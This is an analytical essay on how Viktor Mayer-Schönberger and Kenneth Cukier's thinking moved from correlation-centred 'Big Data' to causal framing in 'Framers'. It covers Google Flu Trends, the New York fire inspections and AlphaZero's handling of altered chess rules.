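# Viktor Mayer-Schönberger from Big Data to Framers: correlation, causes and human judgement

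## What Big Data claimed about correlation and causes in 2013

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger works at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, as its professor of internet governance and regulation. He has written several books on how societies use information, some with the journalist Kenneth Cukier, who was data editor of *The Economist* when their first book together came out.

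Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier (2013) argued in *Big Data* that when people make decisions, it is often enough to know what tends to happen together, without knowing why. Eight years later, in *Framers*, they and the management scholar Francis de Véricourt argued that people decide well because they think about causes.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier admit that big data has no strict definition. They use the term for what people can do with information at a large scale but not at a smaller one. Most of their cases are machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They think it is misleading to describe this as teaching computers to think. In their account, the software applies mathematics to huge amounts of data to calculate probabilities, such as the probability that an email is spam.

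### Three changes in handling data

*The Rise of Big Data*, Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger's 2013 summary of the book for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, describes three changes that this way of working requires.

*Big Data* argues for using all the data, or nearly all, instead of a sample. A random sample of several hundred voters can predict how a whole state will vote, but if a pollster wants to know about single, university-educated Asian American women under 30, the sample may contain only a couple of them. Complete records solve this problem and also let analysts ask questions that nobody had in mind when collecting the data. The book calls this approach "n = all", where n is the number of observations.

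Analysts must also put up with messy data. In the 1990s IBM built a translation system from the French and English transcripts of the Canadian parliament, which were clean but limited. Google later used billions of web pages of very uneven quality, and its translations were better.

The third change, from causes to correlations, is the contentious one. Two things are correlated if they tend to change together, and one causes the other if changing it changes the other. A correlation can support a prediction without showing causation. For example, Farecast, a service that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni built to predict air fares, used records of past fares to estimate whether a price would rise or fall. It had no information about unsold seats or any other cause of price changes. By 2012, according to the book, it was right 75 percent of the time and saved travellers an average of $50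 a ticket. A traveller deciding whether to buy today or wait a week loses little by not knowing what causes price changes, because they are not trying to change the price.

The authors claimed more for correlation in some passages than in others. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay they are fairly careful. They write that knowing causes is desirable, but that causes are often extremely hard to find and "in many instances" people will have to give up the search. They say big data answers what, not why, "and often that's good enough". The book is less consistent. When discussing Amazon's automatic recommendations, which sold far more than the reviews by the company's own critics, the authors drop the "often" and say that knowing what is simply good enough. Another sentence, quoted by the review site Mal Warwick on Books, makes a stronger claim: "The ideal of identifying causal mechanisms is a self-congratulatory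 illusion". In the essay, the same phrase about illusion applies only to the many occasions on which people wrongly believe they have found a cause.

Other passages, however, keep a role for causes and theory. Grácio's *Big Data* (2024), a selection of extracts from the English edition, includes the line that causality "won't be discarded, but it is being knocked off its pedestal" and the concession that some jobs, such as designing a critical airplane part, will still need causal studies and controlled experiments. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also reject the 2008 claim by Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, that the abundance of data had made scientific theory obsolete. They call the idea of analysis without any conceptual model ridiculous, since analysts rely on theory when they choose data and tools and when they interpret the results.

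*Big Data* mostly argues that correlations are quicker and cheaper to find than causes, so for many everyday purposes it makes sense to start with them, and often one can stop there. The sentence about the "ideal" of finding mechanisms does not fit this argument, and a reader who remembers only that sentence will think the book is more radical than most of it is.

### Premature babies

The most persuasive example in *Big Data* is medical. Carolyn McGregor and colleagues at the University of Ontario Institute of Technology and IBM developed software that monitors premature babies for infection. It tracks 16 vital signs, including heart rate, breathing, temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen, which together produce about 1,260 data points a second. The software can detect the possible start of an infection from small changes in these signs 24 hours before symptoms appear.

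One of the patterns was that very steady vital signs often came before a serious infection, although a doctor at the end of a shift would naturally take steadiness as a good sign. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier suggest that the baby's body may be preparing for the infection, but say nobody can be sure, because the data show only a correlation.

The warning is useful without an explanation because doctors already know how to treat an infection. They can use the correlation to decide when to act, but they rely on causal knowledge that medicine acquired in other ways to decide what to do. They would not treat the child by making its pulse less steady. So the case supports using correlations alongside causal knowledge more than it supports doing without causes. The evidence of benefit is also thinner than the tone suggests. The book states outright that big data saves lives, while the essay says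 that "eventually, this technique will enable doctors to act earlier", and neither passage counts the infections caught or the deaths avoided.

### Brickwork and fires in New York

Some New York landlords illegally divide dwellings to hold up to ten times as many people as they were designed for, and these buildings are far more likely than others to catch fire. The city received about 25,000 complaints about them a year and had 200 inspectors. Mike Flowers, the city's first director of analytics, and a small team tried to find the complaints that mattered most.

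They began with a list of all 900,000 buildings in the city (property lots, in the book's version). They added records from 19 agencies, including tax liens, cuts in utility service, ambulance visits and complaints about rodents. Then they compared this data with five years of fire records, ranked by severity. As expected, a building's type and age predicted fires. Less obviously, buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had a lower risk of severe fire.

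The team used these correlations to rank the complaints. With the new ranking, the share of visits on which inspectors ordered people to leave the building rose from 13 percent to 70 percent. O'Reilly's *Predictive data analytics is saving lives and taxpayer dollars in New York* reports Flowers's own estimate of a five-fold return on the inspectors' time, which agrees with this increase. Both numbers measure how well the city chose where to send inspectors, not how many fires it prevented.

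The correlation was enough for deciding where to send inspectors. If two complaints arrive and one of the buildings has a recent brickwork permit, the inspector should probably visit the other building first, whatever the reason for the link.

Suppose, though, that the city had wanted fewer fires and had offered to pay for new brickwork. The result of such an intervention, a deliberate change to the world, would depend on causes and not on correlation alone. The city could not learn from its permit records whether the subsidy would work. Perhaps owners who look after their walls also look after their wiring, in which case a careless owner's building would have the same fire hazards inside after its brickwork was replaced. And once every building had new brickwork, permits would no longer identify the careful owners, so the city would lose a good predictor. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger do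 not discuss a subsidy in the New York case; this report adds it to their example.

It is harder to say whether a particular building that burned down last winter would have burned if its owner had renewed the brickwork in the autumn. The answer is a counterfactual, a claim about how things would be if something were different. Records of other buildings can help answer this, but only when combined with some idea of how fires start and spread.

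The longer version of the story in *Big Data in the Big Apple*, an extract from the book, shows where the brickwork variable came from (Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, 2013). The analysts went out with the inspectors. One experienced chief said that the building they were about to enter would be no problem, but he could not quite say why. The analysts worked out that he had noticed new bricks on the outside and took them as a sign that the owner cared about the place. They then looked for permit data, which improved the system's predictions. The link began as the chief's hunch about why some buildings are safe, but the essay leaves this out, so a reader of the essay alone would suppose that the computer had found the link by itself.

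The essay also claims more than the data allow when it says that none of the characteristics in the database caused fires and that they only went along with a higher or lower risk. A correlation can neither establish a cause nor rule one out. A cut in the electricity supply, for example, might well lead tenants to use candles or run a cable from next door, either of which could start a fire.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier saw the danger of acting on a correlation as if it were a cause, and used the example of used cars. In a 2012 competition run by the company Kaggle, statisticians tried to predict which cars at auction would have defects. Orange cars had about half the average defect rate. Perhaps their owners are enthusiasts, or other drivers see them more easily and hit them less often. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier advise against such guessing because it might lead to telling people to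 paint old cars orange to save their engines, which they call ridiculous. They are right, but the auction data don't show this. People know that paint does nothing for an engine because they know roughly how engines work.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier are much less careful with an imaginary case in the opening chapter. If millions of medical records showed that cancer patients who took a certain combination of aspirin and orange juice went into remission, they write, the exact cause might matter less than the fact that the patients survive. This is fair as a remark about mechanism, since doctors can use a drug without knowing how it works, but they do need to know that it works. Patients who are already recovering may find it easier to drink orange juice, in which case giving it to the others would not help them. Prescribing is an intervention, like painting the car, and here the book treats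 a correlation as if it were enough to justify one.

### Why the authors distrusted causal judgement

Big Data argues for correlation partly on the grounds that people judge causes badly. Behavioural economics, which studies how people judge and choose, has found that they see causes where none exist. The book relies on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguishes fast, effortless thinking from slow, laborious thinking, and borrows an example from him. Fred's parents arrived late, the caterers were due soon, and Fred was angry. Readers conclude at once that Fred was angry about his parents, although nothing in the text connects the two. Similarly, parents tell children they caught flu by going out without a hat, and people with an upset stomach blame the last restaurant they ate in. The authors expect big data to correct such beliefs by showing that the supposed cause and its effect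 are often barely even correlated.

*Big Data* argues that slow thinking is better at identifying causes but takes a lot of work. The proper way to test a cause is to run an experiment in which it is introduced or removed under controlled conditions, and see whether the effect follows. Even then, the causal link is only highly probable. Experiments also take time and money, and some would be unethical.

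Big Data uses Louis Pasteur's rabies vaccine as its example. In July 1885 Pasteur gave it to Joseph Meister, a nine-year-old whom a rabid dog had attacked. The boy lived, and the newspapers credited Pasteur with saving him. But by the book's figures, only about one in seven people bitten by a rabid dog develops the disease, so Meister had roughly an 85 percent chance of surviving without treatment. The vaccine could work in general and still have made no difference to him. This is sound counterfactual reasoning. To test by experiment whether the vaccine works in general, researchers would have to withhold it from a control group and let some of its members die.

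Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier conclude from this that researchers should usually look for correlations before causes. Correlations are inexpensive to find, and researchers can use them to decide which possible causes deserve an experiment. Two years after the book, Mayer-Schönberger made the same argument more modestly in an interview for Pirelli's *Big Data*. He said that people sometimes have to act before there is time to find the cause, and that knowing "what" helps them in the meantime. He also thought that the biggest danger of big data was the temptation to read a "why" into results that show only a "what".

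However, people's tendency to jump to false causes is a good reason to check their causal beliefs, but a weaker reason to do without them, particularly when the decision is about changing something. Correlations can mislead too, and *Big Data* itself warns that larger data sets produce more spurious ones.

### The limits they set

The firmest limit that Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger set on the use of big data concerns punishment. Police in Los Angeles, Memphis and other American cities were already using software to predict where crimes would occur, and the two writers expected such systems to start making predictions about named people. They argue that punishing people for something they have not yet done denies free will, and that the law should judge people only by what they do, not by what data suggest they are likely to do. They would object even if the predictions were accurate. They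 imagine social workers who could tell with 95 percent accuracy which teenagers would become pregnant or leave school, and argue that even an offer of help could then work as a penalty, because it would mark the teenager out in the eyes of others.

*Big Data* also warns against trusting bad numbers. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, measured its progress by counting enemy dead. *The Dictatorship of Data*, an essay adapted from the book for MIT Technology Review, cites a 1977 survey in which only 2 percent of American generals considered the body count a valid measure. One general said that many units had exaggerated it because people like McNamara took such an interest. McNamara had encountered something similar at the Ford Motor Company, where managers under orders to use up old parts before starting a new model dumped them in a river. More data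 of the same kind would not have helped the army or Ford, because the people who supplied the figures had reason to distort them. The essay concludes that common sense must be allowed to overrule the spreadsheet. The book opens by presenting Google's attempt to track influenza through search terms as a success, but the project later became the critics' favourite example of misplaced trust.

The essay ends with a defence of human invention. Adapting a line often attributed to Henry Ford, the authors write that if he had asked big-data algorithms what his customers wanted, the answer would have been "a faster horse". Data record what already exists, and no amount of data can confirm an idea for something that does not exist yet. The authors therefore want to keep room for creativity, intuition and intellectual ambition, and they also defend risk-taking, accident and even error. They do not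 list causal thinking, which in 2013 they treated mainly as a habit that leads people astray. They did not count it among the strengths of the human mind until *Framers*.

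## From the critics of Big Data to a new book, 2013 to 2021

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier open *Big Data* with its best-known example, Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated the spread of influenza in the United States from Google searches. When a new flu virus, H1N1, appeared in 2009, there was no vaccine at first. Health officials could only try to slow the virus down, and for that they needed to know where it was. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, collected reports from doctors, but its information was always a week or two old because people put off seeing a doctor, the reports took time to arrive, and the agency added them up only once a week.

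Google had its data immediately. Its engineers compared the frequency of Americans' 50 million most common search terms, over time and by region, with the CDC's flu records for 2003 to 2008. As Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger describe it, an algorithm ranked all the terms by how closely they followed the flu figures and then tried combinations, without anyone deciding in advance which terms would be useful. The engineers tested about 450 million formulas against the actual figures for 2007 and 2008, and kept one with 45 terms, such as "headache" and "runny nose". According to the book, the formula gave officials a faster and more useful indicator during the 2009 outbreak than government statistics did.

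### Why the flu estimates failed

*Nature* reported in 2013 that Google's flu estimates for the winter of 2012–13 were about double the CDC's figures, as *The Philosophers' Magazine* recounts. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay that spring, Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger wrote that Google might have overestimated flu the previous December, and that search habits change constantly and respond to news reports. They saw this as a reminder that predictions are only probabilities, and added that the system had still pointed in the right general direction.

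The political scientist David Lazer and colleagues were much harsher in *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in March 2014. They found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, so the errors were not limited to the bad winter. A simple forecast from CDC figures that were already a couple of weeks old was more accurate than Google's.

They gave two main reasons. Google had 50 million search terms to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, so some terms would fit well without being related to flu. Searches about high school basketball, for instance, followed the flu figures closely because both peak in winter. Google had also assumed that the relationship between searches and illness would stay constant, but its engineers kept changing the search engine and people changed how they used it.

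Lazer and colleagues also contradicted the story that opens *Big Data*. They wrote that the original system completely missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. That outbreak began in spring, outside the usual flu season, and the formula was of little use because it had partly learned to detect winter.

The failure of Flu Trends matters more to the argument than an ordinary software failure would, because Flu Trends only had to predict flu, not reduce it. Like the ranking of New York's fire risks, this task should have needed only a correlation, and it was the kind of task where the argument of *Big Data* had looked safest.

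Tim Harford, an economist and columnist who later endorsed *Framers*, argued in the *Financial Times* in 2014 that "a theory-free analysis of mere correlations is inevitably fragile", because an analyst who does not know what lies behind a correlation cannot know what might make it break down. He gave two possible explanations for the error in Google's flu estimates. Alarming news stories in December 2012 may have led healthy people to search for flu, or Google may have caused the problem itself when it began suggesting diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Someone with even a rough idea of why people search for flu would have known to distrust the estimates in a week of frightening headlines.

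The search data were still useful. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's estimates with the CDC's older figures, and recalibrating regularly, gave more accurate results than either source alone. They objected to using the correlation as a substitute for the official count.

### The social scientists' defence of causes

Researchers who worked with large data sets also had objections. *Causation, Correlation, and Big Data in Social Science Research* (Cowls and Schroeder, 2015) reported interviews with 26 of them. Cowls and Schroeder, who worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, as Mayer-Schönberger did, chose these from more than 125 interviews in a larger project because they dealt most directly with causation and correlation. The interviews therefore show how some leading researchers reasoned, but not how common their opinions were.

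Several interviewees worried about coincidences. The computer scientist Mike Cafarella recalled that for some years the American stock market had moved closely with butter production in Bangladesh. Patrick McSharry, a forecaster at Oxford, pointed out that if an analyst tests 100 unrelated series at the usual 5 percent level of significance, about five will pass by chance. At that rate, 50 million unrelated search terms would produce 2.5 million false matches. Google's engineers guarded against many of these by keeping only the strongest terms and checking them against separate years, but a coincidence that recurs every winter would pass such a check.

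David Jensen, also a computer scientist, said that social scientists want to uncover the causal processes by which social systems work, and that data alone do not reveal them. Yet the interviewees were not hostile to exploring data without a hypothesis. The psychologist James Pennebaker had found that the use of small words such as "I", "the" and "and" in American university application essays correlated with how the students later did. He had not chosen those words beforehand. Richard Webber, a geographer with a background in marketing, recommended starting with such patterns, proposing explanations, and then investigating the most promising ones in detail. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier had recommended much the same order.

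Cowls and Schroeder disagreed with the book mainly about where correlations are enough. They accepted that a business may need nothing more. A shop that can persuade buyers of one product to buy another does not have to explain why, as long as the offer works often enough. But they argued that a finding in social science adds nothing lasting unless researchers can fit it into what they already know about causes.

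The concession to business gives correlation slightly too much credit. A shop that makes an offer and watches whether sales rise is running a rough experiment, and it learns that the offer has an effect. Cowls and Schroeder come close to this point in a footnote rejecting the book's suggestion that big data and experiments do not go together. Researchers had already run experiments on Facebook, including one on voting with 61 million people. This weakens one of the book's reasons for stopping at correlations, that experiments are slow and expensive, because on a large website they may be quick and cheap.

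### Mayer-Schönberger's position in 2014 and 2015

Mayer-Schönberger returned to the subject several times in these years. His speech *Diktatur der Daten* ("Dictatorship of Data"), published in May 2014, stayed close to the argument of *Big Data*. He argued that many of the causal connections people are proud of cannot be proved and rest on prejudice, and he called correlation a humbler way to understand a complicated world. In the case of the premature babies, he said, knowing "what" without "why" was enough.

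Mayer-Schönberger was stricter about blame. Parole boards in many American states were already using predictions of whether a prisoner would be involved in a murder after release. Holding someone responsible requires knowing what caused what, and he called deciding guilt by correlation a misuse. He feared that people would keep doing it because they are conditioned to see causes, even when they are quite wrong. He ended by asking for room for human originality, irrationality and the freedom to decide against the data. The speech treats causal reasoning mostly as a temptation, while *Framers* would later count it among the great human strengths.

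By the end of the year he sounded more conciliatory. Jennifer Chan (2014) asked him about causality and correlation in *Viktor Mayer-Schonberger on Big Data's Role in Society and Culture*, an interview for the technology site Dataconomy. "I am not arguing that causality is no longer important," he replied. He described correlation as a first step that shows what is happening before anyone claims to know the cause, and as a filter that helps researchers investigate causes better. He said the search for causes was not dead, but people had to be humble about how much they could know.

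Mayer-Schönberger's fullest statement is a German essay from March 2015, *Was ist Big Data?* ("What is Big Data?"), in the journal *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*. He wrote that researchers would more often establish the "what" before the "why". Sometimes the "what" would be enough, at least for the time being, and in many other cases it would help the later search for causes. He added that researchers could use big data to test many slightly different hypotheses and then focus on the best.

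This is milder than the book's first chapter, where Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, in the German edition, told society to rid itself of its familiar ideas of causality and rely more on correlations. But the book had already recommended using correlations to choose which causes to investigate. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger had also said that the delivery company UPS could use sensor readings first to identify which vehicle part to replace and then to help look for the underlying fault. In 2014 and 2015 Mayer-Schönberger mostly changed the emphasis, putting the book's moderate passages first and leaving out the sentence about an illusion.

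In the essay, Mayer-Schönberger also responded to criticism of Google Flu Trends. He cited Lazer and colleagues and accepted that the estimates had been badly wrong. He explained that Google had left its statistical model unchanged since 2009 while people's search habits changed. An updated version using data up to 2011 gave a much more accurate estimate for December 2012 and the following months. He concluded that analysts should treat every result as provisional and keep adding new data.

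This is a serious reply, and the improvement Lazer and colleagues got by recalibrating supports it. An analyst can refit a formula without knowing why its estimates have drifted. But somebody has to notice the drift, and Google could do so only by comparing its estimates with the slower CDC figures that Flu Trends was meant to anticipate. Refitting is also too slow for a sudden change, such as a week of alarming news. And Mayer-Schönberger's defence of correlation itself relies on a causal explanation, that the estimates went wrong because people had begun to search differently.

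One passage in the essay does anticipate the main argument of *Framers*, published six years later. Chris Anderson had claimed that data made theory obsolete. Mayer-Schönberger replied that big data can generate and test variations on a hypothesis very quickly but cannot produce abstract theories. Only people can do that, he wrote, so they remain central to making knowledge. In 2015, however, he immediately drew the gloomy conclusion that because every analysis of data relies on human theories, it also carries their weaknesses, and even the best analysis cannot free people from the resulting distortions.

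### Two accounts of how *Framers* began

Cukier has explained how the books are related more directly than Mayer-Schönberger has. In *Framers*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking podcast episode about the new book, he told the interviewer Rob Johnson that after *Big Data* came out, people called him and Mayer-Schönberger evangelists and cheerleaders for big data and AI. He accepted the title willingly, although in 2013 the two had described themselves as heralds of big data more than its evangelists. But he thought it unfair that critics accused them of giving up on causality and of trusting data without a model. "We met them halfway, if you will," he said. In his view, correlations are often good enough, causality is "still the gold standard", and he and his co-author had "always presumed that the data would exist in a model".

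Cukier also gave political reasons. AI was improving, and companies were adopting it, faster than even the two optimists had expected. At the same time, populism and authoritarianism were growing and, he thought, public debate was narrowing. He feared that together these trends would give AI too much authority and make people count for less. He placed the new book between two groups. One, which he associated with Silicon Valley, wants machines to make decisions such as whether to approve a loan, because people are biased. The other trusts instinct and distrusts reflection, and he named Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro as examples.

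The first group starts from a premise that *Big Data* had done much to popularise. The book relied on Daniel Kahneman's work on biased judgement to argue that people should trust their causal intuitions less. In the podcast, Cukier named Kahneman again, but as an example of what he and his co-authors wanted to get away from. They would write about what people do well instead. He still held that people see causes where there are none, but he told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that this was "not such a bad thing", because it presumes that the world is understandable and lets people apply lessons from one situation to another.

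This is the clearest change between 2013 and 2021, though Cukier did not present it as one. In both years he believed that people are quick to find causes and often wrong about them, and no new finding about human psychology prompted the change. In 2013 he and Mayer-Schönberger treated this tendency as a reason to rely on the data, and in 2021 he treated it as a drawback of a valuable ability. Both views can be right, and which matters more depends on the decision. A parent who blames flu on a missing hat would do better to look at the data, but someone planning something nobody has done before has no data on it and must reason from causes.

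Mayer-Schönberger told the story differently, without mentioning the critics, in a conversation with Andy Fitch published as *The Framing Phase*. He said the three authors first meant to compare how people and machines make decisions, and to ask whether machines might one day make them better. Then they realised that machines might eventually choose more rationally between two given options, but that somebody first has to come up with the options. He thought people were good at this and computers could not yet do it, and that even a very skilled choice would not help much if all the options were conventional.

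The two accounts are compatible, since a project can have several origins, but Mayer-Schönberger's also suggests how both books could be right. A traveller using Farecast can buy a ticket now or wait, and a correlation helps the traveller choose. It would not help the traveller think of taking the train or holding the meeting by telephone. On this reading, *Framers* is about how people think of options before they make the kind of choice *Big Data* was about.

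But the first book did not have that limit. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier wrote in its opening chapter that the move from "why" to "what" would profoundly change how people make decisions and understand reality. They did leave invention to human creativity, as the remark about Henry Ford's faster horse shows, but they did not connect invention with understanding causes. The division of labour between the two books is a good idea, but it was introduced only in the second book.

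### Did they always presume a model?

Cukier repeated his defence in a later interview with David Brenner, *Featured Interview with Kenneth Cukier*, where he called *Framers* "in effect a sequel" to *Big Data*. He said that people do not use data in a vacuum but rely on a model. He meant partly a statistical model, but more fundamentally a mental one, the picture of the world that a person brings to the data. Someone who sees a rainforest as timber will think it worth more cut down, and someone who sees it as the planet's lungs will not.

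If he means a statistical model, he is clearly right that the authors "always presumed" one, but the point is minor. Flu Trends was a statistical model, and the book reports that Google tested some 450 million such models. No critic thought that the data had produced flu estimates without a formula. Harford complained that the formula contained no idea of why people search.

If he means a theory about the subject, the 2013 writings support him in part. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier had rejected Anderson's claim about the end of theory. Their best cases also fit what Cukier told the Institute for New Economic Thinking, that before there is a model "there's a mental model". New York's brickwork variable came from an inspector's hunch about careful owners. Even Flu Trends began with a theory, which Mayer-Schönberger stated in 2015, that people mostly look up flu when they or others close to them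 have it. That is a claim about causes, and it stopped holding if healthy people searched because of the news.

But when Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier told the story in 2013, they played this down. In the book they granted that Google's staff had expected the useful terms to be about flu, but insisted that the system did not depend on what the terms meant. In the essay they asked whether a person searched because they felt ill, heard sneezing nearby or had read worrying news, and answered that Google's system "doesn't know, and it doesn't care". They meant this as praise. "Sometimes, we just have to let the data speak," they wrote elsewhere in the essay. As late as 2015 Mayer-Schönberger maintained that knowledge comes primarily from the data, and that the model had mattered more in the past because data were scarce.

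So Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger did presume a model, but they gave it a minor part, and the critics were right to notice. By Cukier's own summary, people had accused the two of trusting data without a model and of giving up on causality. Presuming a model does not answer the second charge, because a model need not contain any causes, as Flu Trends showed. Cukier's better evidence against that charge is the passages in which they called causes desirable and kept a place for experiments. Even these passages fall short of treating causality as a "gold standard", and in 2013 they had also written, with some satisfaction, that causality was coming off its pedestal.

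## What Framers argued in 2021 about people and machines

People always deal with situations through simplified pictures of how parts of the world work, which Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and de Véricourt call frames. A frame keeps what matters for the task and leaves out the rest, so somebody launching a rocket needs a different frame from somebody measuring a garden. Mayer-Schönberger told Fitch that he can safely assume the Earth is flat when he measures his garden, because allowing for its curve would only complicate the sums.

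In *Framers*, framing means using a frame to produce options before making a decision. Psychologists already used the word for something else. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's "framing effect" is a change in people's choices when only the description changes. Calum Chace, who reviewed the book for *Forbes*, gives an example in which 93 percent of students registered early when they read that late registration carried a penalty, but only 67 percent did when they read about a discount for registering early. *Excerpt of Framers* (Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and de Véricourt, 2021) points out that Kahneman and Tversky saw a flaw in human reasoning, whereas framing in the book's sense is something people do deliberately and can get better at.

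### Causes, what-ifs and limits

Framers argued that causal beliefs let people apply a lesson from one case to another. Cukier told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that someone who has watched butter melt on a stove can predict what might happen to zinc in a furnace. The prediction draws on what the person learned about heat from watching the butter.

People then use counterfactuals to come up with options. Mayer-Schönberger's example in an interview with Baillie Gifford (2022) is getting home from central London. The traveller considers a taxi, the Underground, a bicycle and walking, and imagines how each would turn out. The taxi is comfortable but may get stuck in traffic, and the bicycle may be quicker but sweatier.

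Without constraints, though, the traveller could keep inventing options all night. Constraints keep the options few and usable. For example, a driver with a flat tyre looks for a jack and a wrench rather than an anti-gravity device. Framers recommends two constraints in particular, which are to look first at small changes, because they are more likely to happen and easier to control, and at things people can influence.

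People can also adjust the constraints. In 1978 Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler became the first to climb Everest without bottled oxygen. Earlier expeditions had taken a slow ascent for granted. In Haufe New Management's interview *We see the forest, not just the trees*, Mayer-Schönberger says the pair saw they could change the speed. If they went up and down fast enough, the lack of oxygen would not last long enough to kill them.

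Mayer-Schönberger regards the Everest climb as framing, because Messner and Habeler were still thinking as mountaineers. Reframing means replacing a frame that no longer fits. For example, when the chemist Otto Hahn bombarded uranium with neutrons, he could not explain the results in chemical terms. He wrote to the physicist Lise Meitner, who recognised nuclear fission.

*Framers* advises people to reframe rarely. Mayer-Schönberger's reasons are that reframing seldom succeeds and that people hardly improve at it with practice, whereas they get better at framing even by watching a film and wondering who the killer is. He gives no figures for how often reframing fails. Morgan (2022), in *In the frame?*, a review for *The Psychologist*, lists the book's heroes, from Einstein and the Wright brothers to the founder of IKEA, and observes that they are more specifically reframers. Readers meet the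 few people whose new frame worked and hardly any whose new frame failed, so they may well come away wanting to try reframing, despite the book's advice.

### Two pitchers and two Earths

Mayer-Schönberger explains counterfactuals to Fitch with a riddle. Someone has unlimited water and two unmarked pitchers, a five-quart and a three-quart, and must get exactly four quarts into one of them. He does not give the answer, but solving the riddle uses every part of the theory.

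The frame reduces the problem to how much each pitcher can hold and how much is in it. The causal knowledge is that when one pitcher is poured into the other, the second gains what the first loses. Mayer-Schönberger says the constraints rule out divine intervention. They also rule out guessing by eye, since the pitchers have no marks. The only useful moves left are to fill a pitcher, to empty it, or to pour from one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

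The next step is to use counterfactuals. If the small pitcher had room for just one more quart, topping it up from a full large pitcher would leave four quarts in the large one. The small pitcher must therefore already contain two quarts, which is the amount left in the large pitcher after someone fills it and pours off three. The solution takes six moves: fill the large pitcher, fill the small one from it, empty the small one, pour the remaining two quarts into it, refill the large one, and top up the small one.

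A simple computer program can also solve the riddle. There are only 24 combinations of amounts in whole quarts, so it can try every possible move from each one and soon find the answer. The riddle illustrates framing, but it doesn't show that machines can't do it. The authors could fairly reply that somebody had to tell the program what counts as a move.

Climate science is a better example of what counterfactuals can add to data. Cukier told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that a record of rising temperatures does not by itself show that people are responsible. In the 1850s Eunice Foote found that carbon dioxide heats up more in sunlight than ordinary air and cools more slowly, which is part of the causal mechanism. In the 1980s Inez Fung, then working for NASA, used a simulation to compare how temperatures would change on an Earth with people and on one without them.

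Suppose, with invented numbers, that thermometers show a rise of 1 degree. A model gives the same rise when it includes human emissions and 0.1 degrees when it leaves them out, so its estimate of the human contribution is 0.9 degrees. A longer temperature record could not replace this comparison, because nobody has ever measured the Earth without people. But the estimate is only as good as the physics in the model, so Foote's kind of work has to come first.

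This example also complicates the contrast between people and machines. People chose the question and supplied the causes, but a computer then calculated both versions of the Earth, including a counterfactual that no person could have worked out by hand.

### What the authors say machines cannot do

*Framers* argues in its first chapter that computers and algorithms cannot frame. An AI system "cannot conceive of anything", and it can neither generalise nor explain. Cukier said in an interview that AI has no understanding of causality, so it cannot get from the butter to the zinc and has to learn each new case from scratch. Mayer-Schönberger accepted in an interview with Haufe New Management that machines can permute constraints, or try them in different combinations. But he said they cannot "dream purposefully" and so cannot reduce countless options to the essential ones. He added that a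 machine might find a good solution by chance, "but maybe 1,000 years too late".

De Véricourt focused more on data, saying in the same interview that an algorithm cannot infer much beyond the data people trained it on, so it is little help when something new happens. His example is the vaccine company Biontech. In January 2020, when few cases had been recorded outside Wuhan, its founders foresaw a huge pandemic. They had a frame for how viruses spread through networks of people. He said Pfizer saw that they were right only some weeks after the virus had reached the rest of the world.

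This example shows that a good causal model is valuable when data are scarce. It is poor evidence about machines, because Pfizer's staff were people too. De Véricourt compares one group of human framers with a slower one, and he picked the example after everybody knew who had been right.

### AlphaZero and the altered chessboard

The book's main evidence about machines comes from chess. AlphaZero, a system made by Google DeepMind, started with only the rules and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It then beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time. It gave up pieces readily and favoured mobility over position, and grandmasters found its play alien. Framers argues that AlphaZero had not conceived a new strategy, although it seemed to have, and that people supplied the concepts when they looked at its moves and described them in terms such as "sacrifice".

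The way AlphaZero works makes this harder to accept. It combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network gives every possible move a weight and estimates who will win. The search then plays out possible continuations, concentrating on the moves that the network rates highly. In effect, AlphaZero works out what would happen if it made different moves, and it has learned which moves are worth examining.

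*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a journal article by DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, measures how far the network narrows the choice of openings. Over the first ten moves by each player, the number of openings it treats as plausible is slightly less than the square root of the number that the rules allow. If the rules allowed a million openings, it would treat fewer than a thousand as plausible. Mayer-Schönberger told Haufe New Management that machines "just sample the elements systematically", but within chess AlphaZero does pick out the few options that matter. *Framers* makes a stronger case if it means that people gave AlphaZero the game, the rules and the aim of winning.

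Later research also weakened the statement that the concepts came only from people. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which appeared six months after *Framers*, reports that many human chess concepts could be detected in the network's internal activity, although the network had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, who all then did better on test positions than before. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is. The result fits the belief in *Framers* that people become smarter by abstracting from what AI does, but the ideas were in the network before anybody had described them.

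In the podcast, Cukier proposed a different test, which was to remove a few squares from a chessboard. He said "the computer would fall down completely", while a person would simply adapt. He cited no experiment, but *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), published eight months before the book, came close to such an experiment. It tested nine changes to the rules of chess, including one that let pawns also move sideways and another that let players capture their own pieces.

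AlphaZero adapted well to the new rules. In the version that allowed sideways pawn moves, they made up 12 percent of all moves. The system also often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is usually a bad exchange in ordinary chess but a sensible one when pawns can do more. Tomašev and colleagues had no other strong players of these games to measure it against, so they relied partly on the judgement of their co-author Kramnik.

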